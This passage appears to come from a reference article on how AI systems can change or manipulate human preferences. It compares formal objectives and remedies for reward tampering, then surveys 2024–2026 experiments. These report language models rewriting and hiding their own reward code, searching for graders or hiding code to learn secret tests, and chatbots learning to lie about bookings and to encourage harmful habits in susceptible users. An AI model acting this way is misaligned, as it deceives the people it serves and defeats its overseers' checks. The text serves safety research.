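Most people would say that the AI should respect natural Bob's wishes. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. A nudge energizes her, and without one she becomes tired again. When tired, she scores inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When energized, she scores inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she'll be tired and won't want it to.

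Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so a general rule that uses only this structure must either influence both or leave both alone. If the right answer is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no such rule can get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues call the right behavior *unidentifiable* from the structure.

The two cases would differ if the states or the scores included whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers can ever include everything relevant, especially in numbers obtained by asking people in different states of mind. A system with open-ended uses will also meet many more such cases than its designers can examine individually. The right answer for Diana is not obvious either, since the nudges may be paternalistic and she may have good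 reason to want to be left in peace.

The missing information often concerns how a change came about. The transition function gives the probability that an action leads to a new θ, but not whether the action worked by giving reasons, by tiring the person out or by lying. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes the related point that when people's moral judgments shift over time, which judgments an AI should follow depends on why they shifted. If people's later decisions reflect more careful thought, the AI should take the change into account, but perhaps it should ignore other changes.

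### Changes that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids deciding which self is right. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if no reachable θ ranks it below inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always passes this test, so the objective, called ParetoUD, also requires Pareto efficiency to avoid selecting inaction needlessly. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy that passes the test is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

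ParetoUD resembles a rule that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires a person to approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD needs no common scale for the different selves, since each one compares policies only by its own scores. Dividing influenced Bob's scores by 20 therefore makes no difference. In the example where both selves preferred that the AI do nothing, ParetoUD selects inaction, unlike real-time reward.

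It allows influence in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Suppose the scores are:

| | Stay undecided | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The three Taylors disagree about which career is best, but all of them rank staying undecided last. Under ParetoUD, the AI may therefore encourage either career but may not do nothing.

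Such agreement is rare in the paper's examples. Natural Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, which seems right, but tired Diana also vetoes every nudge. Every self the AI could bring about has a veto, including selves that nobody has any reason to want. Suppose the AI could also make Taylor content to stay undecided, scoring that at 2 and either career at 0. This fourth Taylor would veto both careers even if the AI never brought it about. Giving an AI more ways to change people can therefore leave it with fewer permitted actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes the test, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

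### Layers, beliefs and budgets

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which directly extends this work, criticizes ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. The paper overstates this by calling inaction always Pareto-unambiguously desirable. Inaction always passes the unanimity test, but Taylor's case shows that it can fail the efficiency test. More broadly, the paper argues that unanimity isn't enough without a further account of which changes in a person are acceptable.

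They divide θ into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's request for a burger and her wish to be healthy need not belong to two successive Alices. She may have both at once, in different layers. Kanwal and Tran also separate beliefs, b_t, from preferences, and the AI's action, a_t, from the interaction design, m_t, by which they mean how the system presents information and frames options. With x_t for the state of the world, the transitions become

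(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

The AI maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the layers, and the person must not reject the outcome too strongly when looking back. It also must not take actions that it expects to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences. When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

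The constraint on beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, exposing Bob to them increases his errors, while nudging Diana to exercise need not increase hers. So some of the ambiguity came from combining beliefs and preferences in a single θ. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this approach and point out that it involves its own normative decision, that an AI may not gain by making someone's beliefs worse.

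Kanwal and Tran also give the AI an influence budget. Let π₀ be a baseline policy and d a measure of distance between preferences. The budget B limits the total departure from the baseline:

Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t]) ≤ B

A second limit applies to the distance at each step. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of a teaching program. The program could then change a student about as much as a good teacher would. This is more permissive than requiring every self to agree, but the formula compares only averages. Suppose a feed turns a moderate into a left-wing or right-wing hard-liner with equal probability. Her expected position stays in the center, so the measured distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect the change because it compares the full probability distributions.

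Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave the distances, limits and baseline for others to choose. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works badly when a person's existing course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. In such cases, an AI may have to intervene to preserve the person's agency.

### From one person to a population

θ can also stand for the combined preferences of a group. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI a reason to make people more alike. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier work on collective decisions over time. There, the optimal policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if these lead people to agree later.

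*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on Kanwal and Tran's approach with a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, and the assistant has a model M of them. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V. V moves a fraction α of the way toward M, because people come to resemble the assistant's model of them, and a fraction w of the way toward E, the values that best fit current social conditions. Neighbors' values and random exploration also affect V.

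Leave out those last two influences, and suppose that E moves steadily by 0.01 per step, with w and λ both equal to 0.1. Once everything moves at the same speed, the user lags behind E by

0.01 × (1 + α/λ)/w

The lag is 0.1 without the assistant's influence (α = 0) and 0.3 when α is 0.2. The assistant in this example has no incentive to manipulate anyone. It holds the user back only because its model of her is slightly out of date, which is the basis for Tomašev and colleagues' warning about value lock-in. Trust can hide the problem, since in their model people use an assistant more when it matches their present values, and it will still match a user whose values have fallen behind along with it.

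Unlike a DR-MDP, this model has an outside standard, E, by which one set of values is better than another at a given time. Tomašev and colleagues define E by how well values help people coordinate and prosper under current conditions. They don't offer it as an ethical ideal, and they note that resisting what a society is becoming is sometimes morally necessary.

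## Which remedies carry over from machine reward to human preferences

Everitt and colleagues point out that almost all the remedies in their 2021 paper on reward tampering work in one of two ways. The agent judges the future either by the current value of some variable or by a hidden variable that its actions cannot affect. But a person's current preferences may soon be out of date, and a person may have no hidden, unchanging preferences for an AI to find. No remedy keeps its full guarantee when applied to human preferences, though most still remove some reason to manipulate people.

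### Serving the preferences a person has now

Current-reward-function optimization has a close relative among the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. They call it initial reward:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

An AI that maximizes this sum uses the starting θ for good. Suppose it instead makes a new plan at every step, looking H steps ahead and scoring all of them by the θ the person has at that moment. Its action at step t then maximizes

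E[Σ_{τ=t}^{t+H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_τ, a_τ, s_{τ+1})]

Carroll and colleagues describe this version as essentially identical to TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization. Under both, the AI gets no credit for making a person's later wishes easier to satisfy, so it leaves natural Bob alone.

Both can also keep people as they are, an effect called reward lock-in. Suppose Charlie is about to use a therapy chatbot and currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Designers learn a reward model from him, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to maximize long-term reward under that model. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. The term comes from discussions of "value lock-in", which usually concern whole societies and very advanced AI, but here it applies to one person using one system.

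Bob's case shows how an AI can lock in a person's preferences without any incentive to preserve θ. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure to conspiracy theories at 100 and inaction at −100. The AI that holds to the starting θ and the AI that replans therefore both expose him at every step, and each exposure keeps him a conspiracy theorist. They act differently only if something else, such as chance, returns him to his natural state. The first AI then exposes him again against his wishes, while the second stops. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories whenever anyone checks.

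### When a wish changes the person who has it

Serving someone's present wishes can also lead the person to reject them. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, yet he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him. But once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score every further step at −10.

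An AI that maximizes initial reward makes Derek a poet and keeps him one. His starting θ values that life most, but the life replaces that θ. Because the objective doesn't include the −10, the AI would do the same if it were any other negative number, so the loss in real-time reward has no limit.

Replanning helps a little. The AI still pushes Derek into poetry, because it plans as if he will stay ambitious and enjoy the result, but it stops once he is unhappy. If giving up poetry revives his ambition, the AI will start pushing him again.

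A TI-ignoring recommender chooses clickbait for the same reason. With the scores from the earlier clickbait example, two clickbait items appear to earn 3 + 3 = 6 and two news items 2 + 2 = 4, but the disillusioned reader will score the second clickbait item 0.

An AI that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist but leaves Derek alone, because real-time reward counts Derek's later misery. One could object that Derek knew he would be miserable and wanted to be a poet anyway, so the AI was right to help him. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has, but they accept that readers may judge the case differently.

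### Three assumptions that fail for people

The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents requires θ to be private and state-based. Concluding that a TI-considering agent's only incentive is to preserve θ also requires θ to be uninformative about how the world works. Designers cannot meet these conditions for Alice, but they can often meet them for a machine by keeping the stored numbers hidden and writing a reward function that refers only to the outside world.

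Privacy fails as a remedy because people act on their preferences. In an example devised for this reference, Alice will eat well next week with probability 0.4. Eating well is worth 10 by her present values. Her assistant can make her certain to eat well by frightening her about her health, but the fright is worth −1 by the same values.

- Leave her alone: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- Frighten her: 10 − 1 = 9

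An assistant that serves Alice's present wishes therefore changes her. The path is A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the assistant's action makes Alice afraid, her fear changes what she does, and what she does earns the reward. A TI-ignoring agent disregards how a new θ would change its own later choices, but it still predicts how a new θ would change Alice's.

Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case, which they admit is somewhat implausible. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target, so he drinks one. An AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new standard because he now worries about water and still misses his target.

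They also work through a less artificial case based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a person and a robot put onions into pots and deliver the finished soups on plates. The person's reward is

R_θ = change in score + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered)

Each soup adds 25 to the score and needs three onions and one plate. θ describes what the person enjoys, from only delivering soups at 0 to only delivering onions at 1. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves it, so people come to enjoy whatever they do.

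Suppose θ starts at 0 and the person wanders into a far corner of the kitchen. They could carry an onion back to a pot with almost no extra effort, which would help the score. But this would raise θ to 1/2, making them want to spend more time on onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward gets no credit for the person's onions and one point for each of their plates, so it has a reason to block the way to the pot. A robot that maximizes real-time reward instead blocks the plates until the person takes up onions, because someone who loves onions can get 3 points of enjoyment from each soup rather than 1.

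This example is reasoning about a game. No robot was trained, and the amounts at stake are small. One extra soup is worth as much as the enjoyment of 25 plates, so blocking the person is worthwhile only if the pair loses few or no soups by it. The example is still useful because the robot manipulates someone by getting in the way, without saying anything.

The uninformativeness condition fails for human preferences because they reflect facts about the world. If Alice suddenly dislikes a restaurant, something may be wrong with its kitchen. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that scarcity makes people put more weight on immediate relief, so new impatience may mean that someone is short of money. A TI-considering agent may then have a reason to provoke a change in θ to see what it reveals. A designer can avoid this with a TI-ignoring agent that plans as if it will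 never see later values of θ. Such an assistant won't provoke a change in Alice's preferences to learn from it, but it also won't plan to ask how she liked dinner before it orders the next one.

State-basedness fails if people care about what they will come to want. Suppose Alice counts each week in which she craves burgers as −3, whatever she eats. An assistant that scores by her present θ gains 3 for each week it rids her of the craving, so it has a direct incentive to change her preferences, and she may well want it to. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let reward functions evaluate changes from one θ to another, to represent such wishes. This would drop the assumption that keeps a TI-ignoring agent indifferent to θ. Designers therefore cannot both honor every wish of this kind and guarantee that the AI has no incentive to change anyone's preferences.

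### An AI that foresees a change of mind

A second example devised for this reference uses natural Bob's scores, under which each step without conspiracy theories is worth 10 and each exposure −100. Bob has three steps left with his AI. After the first, a friend will convert him to conspiracy theories for good, unless the AI shields him by hiding the friend's messages. Shielding makes the first step worth 5 instead of 10. The AI's estimates, all by Bob's present values, are:

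| Agent | If it shields Bob | If it does not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 | 10 − 100 − 100 = −190 | shields him |
| TI-ignoring | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | lets the friend convert him, then shows him what he now wants |
| Fixed on the starting θ | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | lets the friend convert him, then refuses his new requests |

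The TI-considering agent foresees that it will serve the converted Bob and that his present self would hate the result, so it would give up anything worth less than 220 to shield him from conversion. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will still be serving natural Bob at the end, so it sees no reason to shield him.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two types depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers can often tell an accident from a correction with a machine, but with Bob they would have to decide whether the friend is misleading him or helping him see the truth. The scores could be exactly the same if the friend instead wanted to persuade him to join a church or give up drinking. An AI that hides friends' messages to preserve a person's opinions would be alarming, but one that never has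 a reason to warn that person about a con man also has a serious fault.

### Preferences as they would have been

Counterfactual reward scores outcomes by the reward function that would have resulted from a safe policy. With a person, the nearest equivalent is what Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, which uses the preferences she would have had if the AI had done nothing:

E[Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

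This objective solves part of the lock-in problem, because the assistant follows preference changes that would have happened anyway, such as Alice's taste for burgers after her move. It gains nothing by talking her into liking burgers, because a taste it created doesn't count.

However, the states s_t in the formula are the actual ones, which depend on what Alice really thinks. If she would have gone on valuing healthy meals at 10, frightening her still earns the AI 9 instead of 4. Similarly, Derek would never have become a poet without the AI, and so he would have kept his ambition. The AI therefore scores every step of his miserable career by the ambition he would have kept. In both cases, the AI moves a person's preferences off their natural course while using that course as its standard.

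The objective also ignores good changes that the AI causes. Suppose a teaching program gets a bored pupil to love mathematics. If she would otherwise have stayed bored, the program keeps judging lessons by the tastes of a bored pupil. Designers of a machine's reward may accept such a loss to protect against tampering, but here the program disregards what the pupil now wants.

Designers could restart the comparison from the person's present state before each decision, but this can bring lock-in back. Suppose Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and would return to his natural state after one step without exposure. Over three steps, the AI estimates that exposing him once more and then stopping yields 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while stopping now yields −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. It exposes him, restarts the comparison, gets the same two estimates, and exposes him again.

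A stricter objective allows the AI to maximize real-time reward only with policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged:

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

This rules out frightening Alice and making Derek a poet, but it also rules out nearly everything else. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, inaction is the only optimal policy. Even an assistant that just saved Alice an hour a day would have to make sure the free hour did not change her.

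### Direct learning without a fixed target

An agent that uses direct learning can't plan to shift its own estimate of θ\* in a favorable direction, because on average its later belief equals its present one. This holds only if θ\* stays the same. Suppose half the people in Alice's position value burgers, but nine out of ten do after a month of reassurance. If the assistant aims to satisfy the preferences she will have next month, it can raise its expected probability that she values burgers from 0.5 to 0.9 by reassuring her, even if its likelihood model is correct.

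The designers therefore have to define θ\* as something that reassurance can't alter. They could use Alice's preferences on a certain date, which amounts to initial reward, or the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, such as complete information and calm reflection. Roderick Firth, a philosopher who proposed such an ideal observer, required it to be omniscient. No one can ask Alice what she would want under those conditions. Inferring it from her ordinary behavior requires separating her values from her mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that a program cannot, in general, learn both from behavior alone.

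Asking her more questions may not reveal θ\*, because her answers can depend on how she is asked. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people favored a medical treatment more when they heard its results as survival rates than as death rates. People's stated preferences also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A likelihood model has to predict all these effects, and even then it doesn't determine which answer expresses θ\*. If asking partly creates the preference, there may have been no answer before she was asked.

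Even a correct θ\* does not prevent manipulation. If Alice truly values healthy eating at 10, the assistant still earns 9 by frightening her and 4 by leaving her alone, because it can use her state of mind, like any other part of the world, to increase its reward under θ\*. Uncertainty about her preferences can also lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with an incentive to learn about its user's preferences might interrogate the user by force.

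Direct learning remains useful for preferences that change slowly. An assistant that assumes Alice has lasting values can treat a passing mood, or an order placed after an advertisement, as weak evidence of those values. It also has a reason to ask her before doing something irreversible.

The suggestion to make an agent TI-ignoring about its own learning method carries over almost unchanged, because the program that learns about Alice is stored in a machine. The protection covers that program, which the designers can keep private, but not Alice's mind.

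### Indifference to a change of mind

Utility indifference compensates an agent so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing an event, such as someone pressing a button. If the event is Alice becoming frightened, compensation gives her assistant the value it would have expected without the change, minus the cost of frightening her. Frightening her is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 and leaving her alone is worth 4, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to frighten her.

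This requires the designers to say exactly which event they are compensating for. That is harder with Alice's opinions than with a two-position button, because her opinions can shift gradually in many directions. The designers must also estimate how each shift would affect the reward.

The news-management problem also becomes more disturbing when the preferences being changed are a person's. Suppose a holiday is worth 10 to Alice if the sun shines and 0 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that her assistant can persuade her to stop caring about holidays whenever the forecast is bad. Like the agent with the coin and the mechanical arm, it can then raise its expected score from 5 to 10. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive, and the standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

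Indifference works better for explicit instructions because an order to stop or switch tasks is a definite event that designers can record. The agent may still manage the news or neglect the stopping mechanism.

### Feedback from someone who has changed

In decoupled approval, the supervisor gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes. This cancels the effect of tampering if the tampering raises the feedback on every action by the same amount. But a change in someone's tastes usually affects their approval of some actions more than others.

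Suppose a user rates real help at 1 and flattery at 0. Whenever her assistant flatters her, however, her next rating of flattery rises to 3, while her rating of help stays at 1. Let p be the share of the time that the assistant flatters her. With decoupled feedback, the average ratings are

- help: 1
- flattery: 3p

If the assistant flatters her less than a third of the time, help gets the higher average and training reduces the flattery. Above a third, training increases it. Without decoupling, the assistant would always ask about flattery just after flattering her, so flattery would get 3 every time and have the higher average no matter how often the assistant flattered her.

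Decoupling therefore gives some protection to an assistant that starts out with good habits, as long as the effect on the user wears off. If she stays fond of flattery, she rates flattery 3 whatever the assistant has just done, so asking her about a different action no longer helps. Asking her in another place doesn't help either, because she still likes flattery there.

Designers could ask people the assistant has not yet influenced. The change in this user's preferences would not affect their answers, but the assistant would learn only what other people like. A person who has changed her mind for good reasons might not want the assistant to favor strangers' answers, or her own earlier ratings, over her current view.

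### Leaving the mind out of the calculation

An agent with a path-specific objective plans as though its actions did not affect a delicate part of the state. If that part is Alice's state of mind, the assistant assumes that she will eat well with probability 0.4 whether or not it frightens her. It expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from frightening her and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone.

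Carroll and colleagues group this method with natural shifts reward because both can refer to preferences as they would have been, but the two differ in Alice's case. Natural shifts reward uses those preferences only to score what happens. The path-specific calculation also uses them to predict what Alice will do, which closes the path that remained open when privacy failed.

The calculation, however, leaves out every effect that passes through someone's mind, including the harmful ones. An assistant that plans as if Derek's ambition will never fade counts no harm from making him a poet. Its safety still depends on the stability condition that Farquhar and colleagues added, that influence the agent doesn't aim at is unlikely to do damage, and Derek's ambition doesn't meet that condition.

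The method suits systems whose purpose doesn't require changing anyone, such as a program that plans routes or finds documents, but it works poorly for teaching and therapy. If a child's interests are the delicate variable, a reading program has no incentive to get the child interested in books. The designers could instead protect only, say, the child's self-esteem, but then they have to decide which parts of a mind the program may try to change.

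### Rewards based on what the AI believes

Hibbard's remedy for faked observations is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, and it can usefully be applied to people too. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to file a tax return. If its reward depends on how satisfied she is afterwards, a convincing false report gets as much reward as a filed return. The assistant gets no reward for the false report if it instead applies her values to what it believes has happened, because it believes the return hasn't been filed.

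The assistant could still lie to her about something else. For example, it might persuade her that filing on time doesn't matter, which changes θ instead of her beliefs about the result. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that also covers this case by scoring each outcome as the person would if her beliefs were correct. Designers would have to separate her beliefs from her preferences, which current reward-learning methods don't do well. They would also have to trust the AI's view of what is correct, even on questions where the AI is wrong or nobody knows the answer.

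Some people want to be fooled temporarily. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a real case of humans feeding false input to their own reward functions. Someone who uses a headset to simulate a walk on Mars doesn't want her assistant to score the experience at zero because she didn't really go there. Whether an illusion counts as a loss depends on whether she agreed to it, and the assistant can't tell that from its beliefs about the outside world.

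### What would make a change legitimate?

Most of these remedies try to remove an AI's incentives to influence people. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that this is not enough, because an AI should avoid preventing legitimate changes in people's values as well as avoid causing illegitimate ones. An assistant that never tried to influence anyone could still keep people's values from changing by giving them what they already like.

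If that is right, designers need a standard for telling the two kinds of change apart, and they cannot derive it from a person's reward functions alone, as the example of Bob and Diana showed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want.

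One reply is to let the person supply the standard. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can make people approve of it, as happens with the contented Alice. His stronger test requires approval both before and after the nudge, but it lets Diana veto her exercise when she is tired.

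Pettigrew has also suggested that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step but find it unclear how people would choose the weights when they face a series of decisions. If people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. Natural Bob's scores may also already include how much he cares about a future self who enjoys conspiracy theories. If so, giving that self a separate weight would count this concern twice.

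Another reply is to judge changes in preferences by what people want to want, as the economist David George proposed. This works as long as these second-order preferences don't shift together with the first-order ones. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes gives her assistant clear guidance. But an AI that can talk someone into smoking might also talk her into being glad that she smokes.

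If designers wrongly assume that people's tastes are fixed, ordinary training objectives can reward manipulation without anyone noticing. Some economists would deny that there is a problem. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, combined with changes in income and other circumstances, explain behavior better than changing tastes do. If they are right, an AI could aim at the stable tastes and treat everything else as circumstance. Carroll and colleagues agree that simpler models have advantages, but they think AI's effects on people are too important to leave out.

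A standard can also judge how a preference changed instead of what it became. Suppose Alice comes to love vegetables either through a cooking course that her assistant suggested and that she could have quit at any time, or because her assistant frightened her with invented statistics. Her final θ may be the same, but she understood what was happening and could stop it only if she took the course. Medicine already has such standards. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent that separate autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness produces. They also note that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and that many people consider this part of their purpose.

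The ability to stop is not always the right test. A smoker might ask her assistant to block every cigarette shop's website for a year and to refuse if she later asks to unblock them. She can't change course during the year, but she asked for that restriction. A feed that gradually interests someone in a subject she never chose is harder to classify, because nobody forced her to change and she didn't direct the change.

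Any test of the process needs a record of how a change came about. The history-based rewards in the reward-tampering paper are suitable because they depend on everything the agent has done and observed. Everitt and colleagues claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem of faked inputs. This function rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. They concede that this is impractical, since designers who knew the policy could program it directly. A more modest version could withhold reward whenever the record shows a lie or a threat. Someone would still have to decide what else should rule out reward, and an agent might find a form of pressure that the record doesn't show.

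So these replies don't remove the need for a normative standard, though it may be less demanding than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting system has every desirable property. This is a fair reason to seek acceptable standards instead of a perfect one. The comparison is weaker for a system that talks to millions of people and learns from each conversation what influences them, because ordinary good manners developed among helpers with far less power to sway people.

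### The remedies compared

The table lists the main guarantee each remedy offers for machine reward, under that remedy's assumptions, and how much of that guarantee still holds when θ belongs to a person.

| Remedy | Guarantee for machine reward | Assumption that breaks | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering optimization | The only incentive regarding θ is to preserve it | θ is private, uninformative and state-based | Some protection from outside manipulation, but also resistance to good changes |
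| TI-ignoring optimization (initial reward with replanning) | No incentive to influence θ | θ is private and state-based | No credit for making later wishes easier to satisfy; the AI follows changes once they have happened |
| Counterfactual reward (natural shifts) | No incentive to influence feedback except to learn from it | θ does not affect the state, and the safe policy leads to the right θ | No credit for satisfying wishes the AI created |
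| Direct learning | No way to plan a favorable shift in the estimate of θ\* | There is a fixed true θ\*, and the likelihood model is correct | Caution about moods and induced behavior, for values that change slowly |
| Utility indifference | No gain from making a given event more or less likely | The change is a definite event, independent of what came before | Less reason to resist or provoke clear instructions |
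| Decoupled feedback | Tampering does not distort what the agent learns | Tampering affects all feedback equally, or errors stay where they arise | Some protection if the effect is brief and manipulation starts out rare |
| Path-specific objectives | No incentive to influence the delicate variables | Those variables are stable, and the designers can model them | No gain from changing minds, but by-products remain |
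| Belief-based rewards | No gain from faking observations | The AI can separate facts from the person's outlook | No gain from deceiving people about results |

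## Experiments on trained language models, 2024 to 2026

An incentive analysis describes what an optimal policy would do, but training a language model does not produce an optimal policy, so researchers need experiments to find out whether real models tamper with their reward or manipulate the people who rate them. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. It is then usually trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from people's ratings, from a reward model that predicts those ratings, or from an automated grader that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. The language model's outputs can affect all three sources of reward.

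### Editing the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reported the first known case of a language model progressing from mild cheating to reward tampering without being trained to tamper. The researchers trained a model on tasks that each allowed a worse kind of cheating than the one before. In an early task, the model could echo a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then let the model edit a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

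The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid what it had done in seven of them. A control model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate it would have made about 137, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Later training the first model not to flatter reduced the tampering substantially but did not end it, and general harmlessness training made no significant difference.

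The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a private scratchpad for planning. It still left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials, whereas an agent that maximized reward would have rewritten it every time. The result is more consistent with a habit of cheating that occasionally carried over to a new opportunity than with the optimal agents in the theorems.

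Tampering is easier to produce when the training tasks allow it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

More recent models also look for their graders. Højmark and colleagues found that snapshots of o3 opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. These models were gaming the grader or gathering information about it rather than rewriting it, though finding the grading script is part of what a model would need to do to alter it.

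### Winning over the user

Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn from this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

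| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants support for a harmful habit | to encourage the habit |
| Booking | wants a ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | reveals an opinion | to agree, however extreme the opinion |

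The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. The four settings correspond to different problems in the theory. A false claim that a booking succeeded is a faked input, like the photograph of a diamond held up to the camera. In the therapy setting, the user already wants the habit, just as a converted Bob already wants conspiracy theories, so the chatbot doesn't need to change anyone. The advice setting comes closest to the path in which an AI earns reward by changing what a person does. The chatbot persuades the simulated user to act, the user enjoys the result, and later ratings go up. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

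Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation suggests why a small minority of susceptible users is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 1 and honest advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98, and one that gives each group the response it rates highly earns 1. The average gain is only 0.02, but the gain in each conversation with a susceptible user is 1. If the model can tell which users are susceptible, training can strengthen encouragement in those conversations without affecting the others.

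The safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. It scored better on standard safety tests, which might have reassured its developers. Tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change even when all the users in training were susceptible, and showed none when only 2% were.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to manipulate users by raising doubts about the trip. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Like the assistant that persuades Alice that late taxes don't matter, the chatbot now influenced what the user wanted instead of faking the result.

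None of this shows that a chatbot can durably change a real person. The simulated users had no preferences that could outlast the conversation, and the researchers decided in advance how those users would react. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. This is evidence that models can change people's beliefs about an answer, but not that they can change people's outlook. The seven-week experiment on X measured attitudes directly, but it tested a news feed rather than a chatbot.

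Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, since some theoretical work predicts more manipulation when a system plans further ahead. Training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly, which they attributed to a weak training method. The experiment therefore leaves the theory's claims about slow influence untested.

### When a model's answers distort its reward

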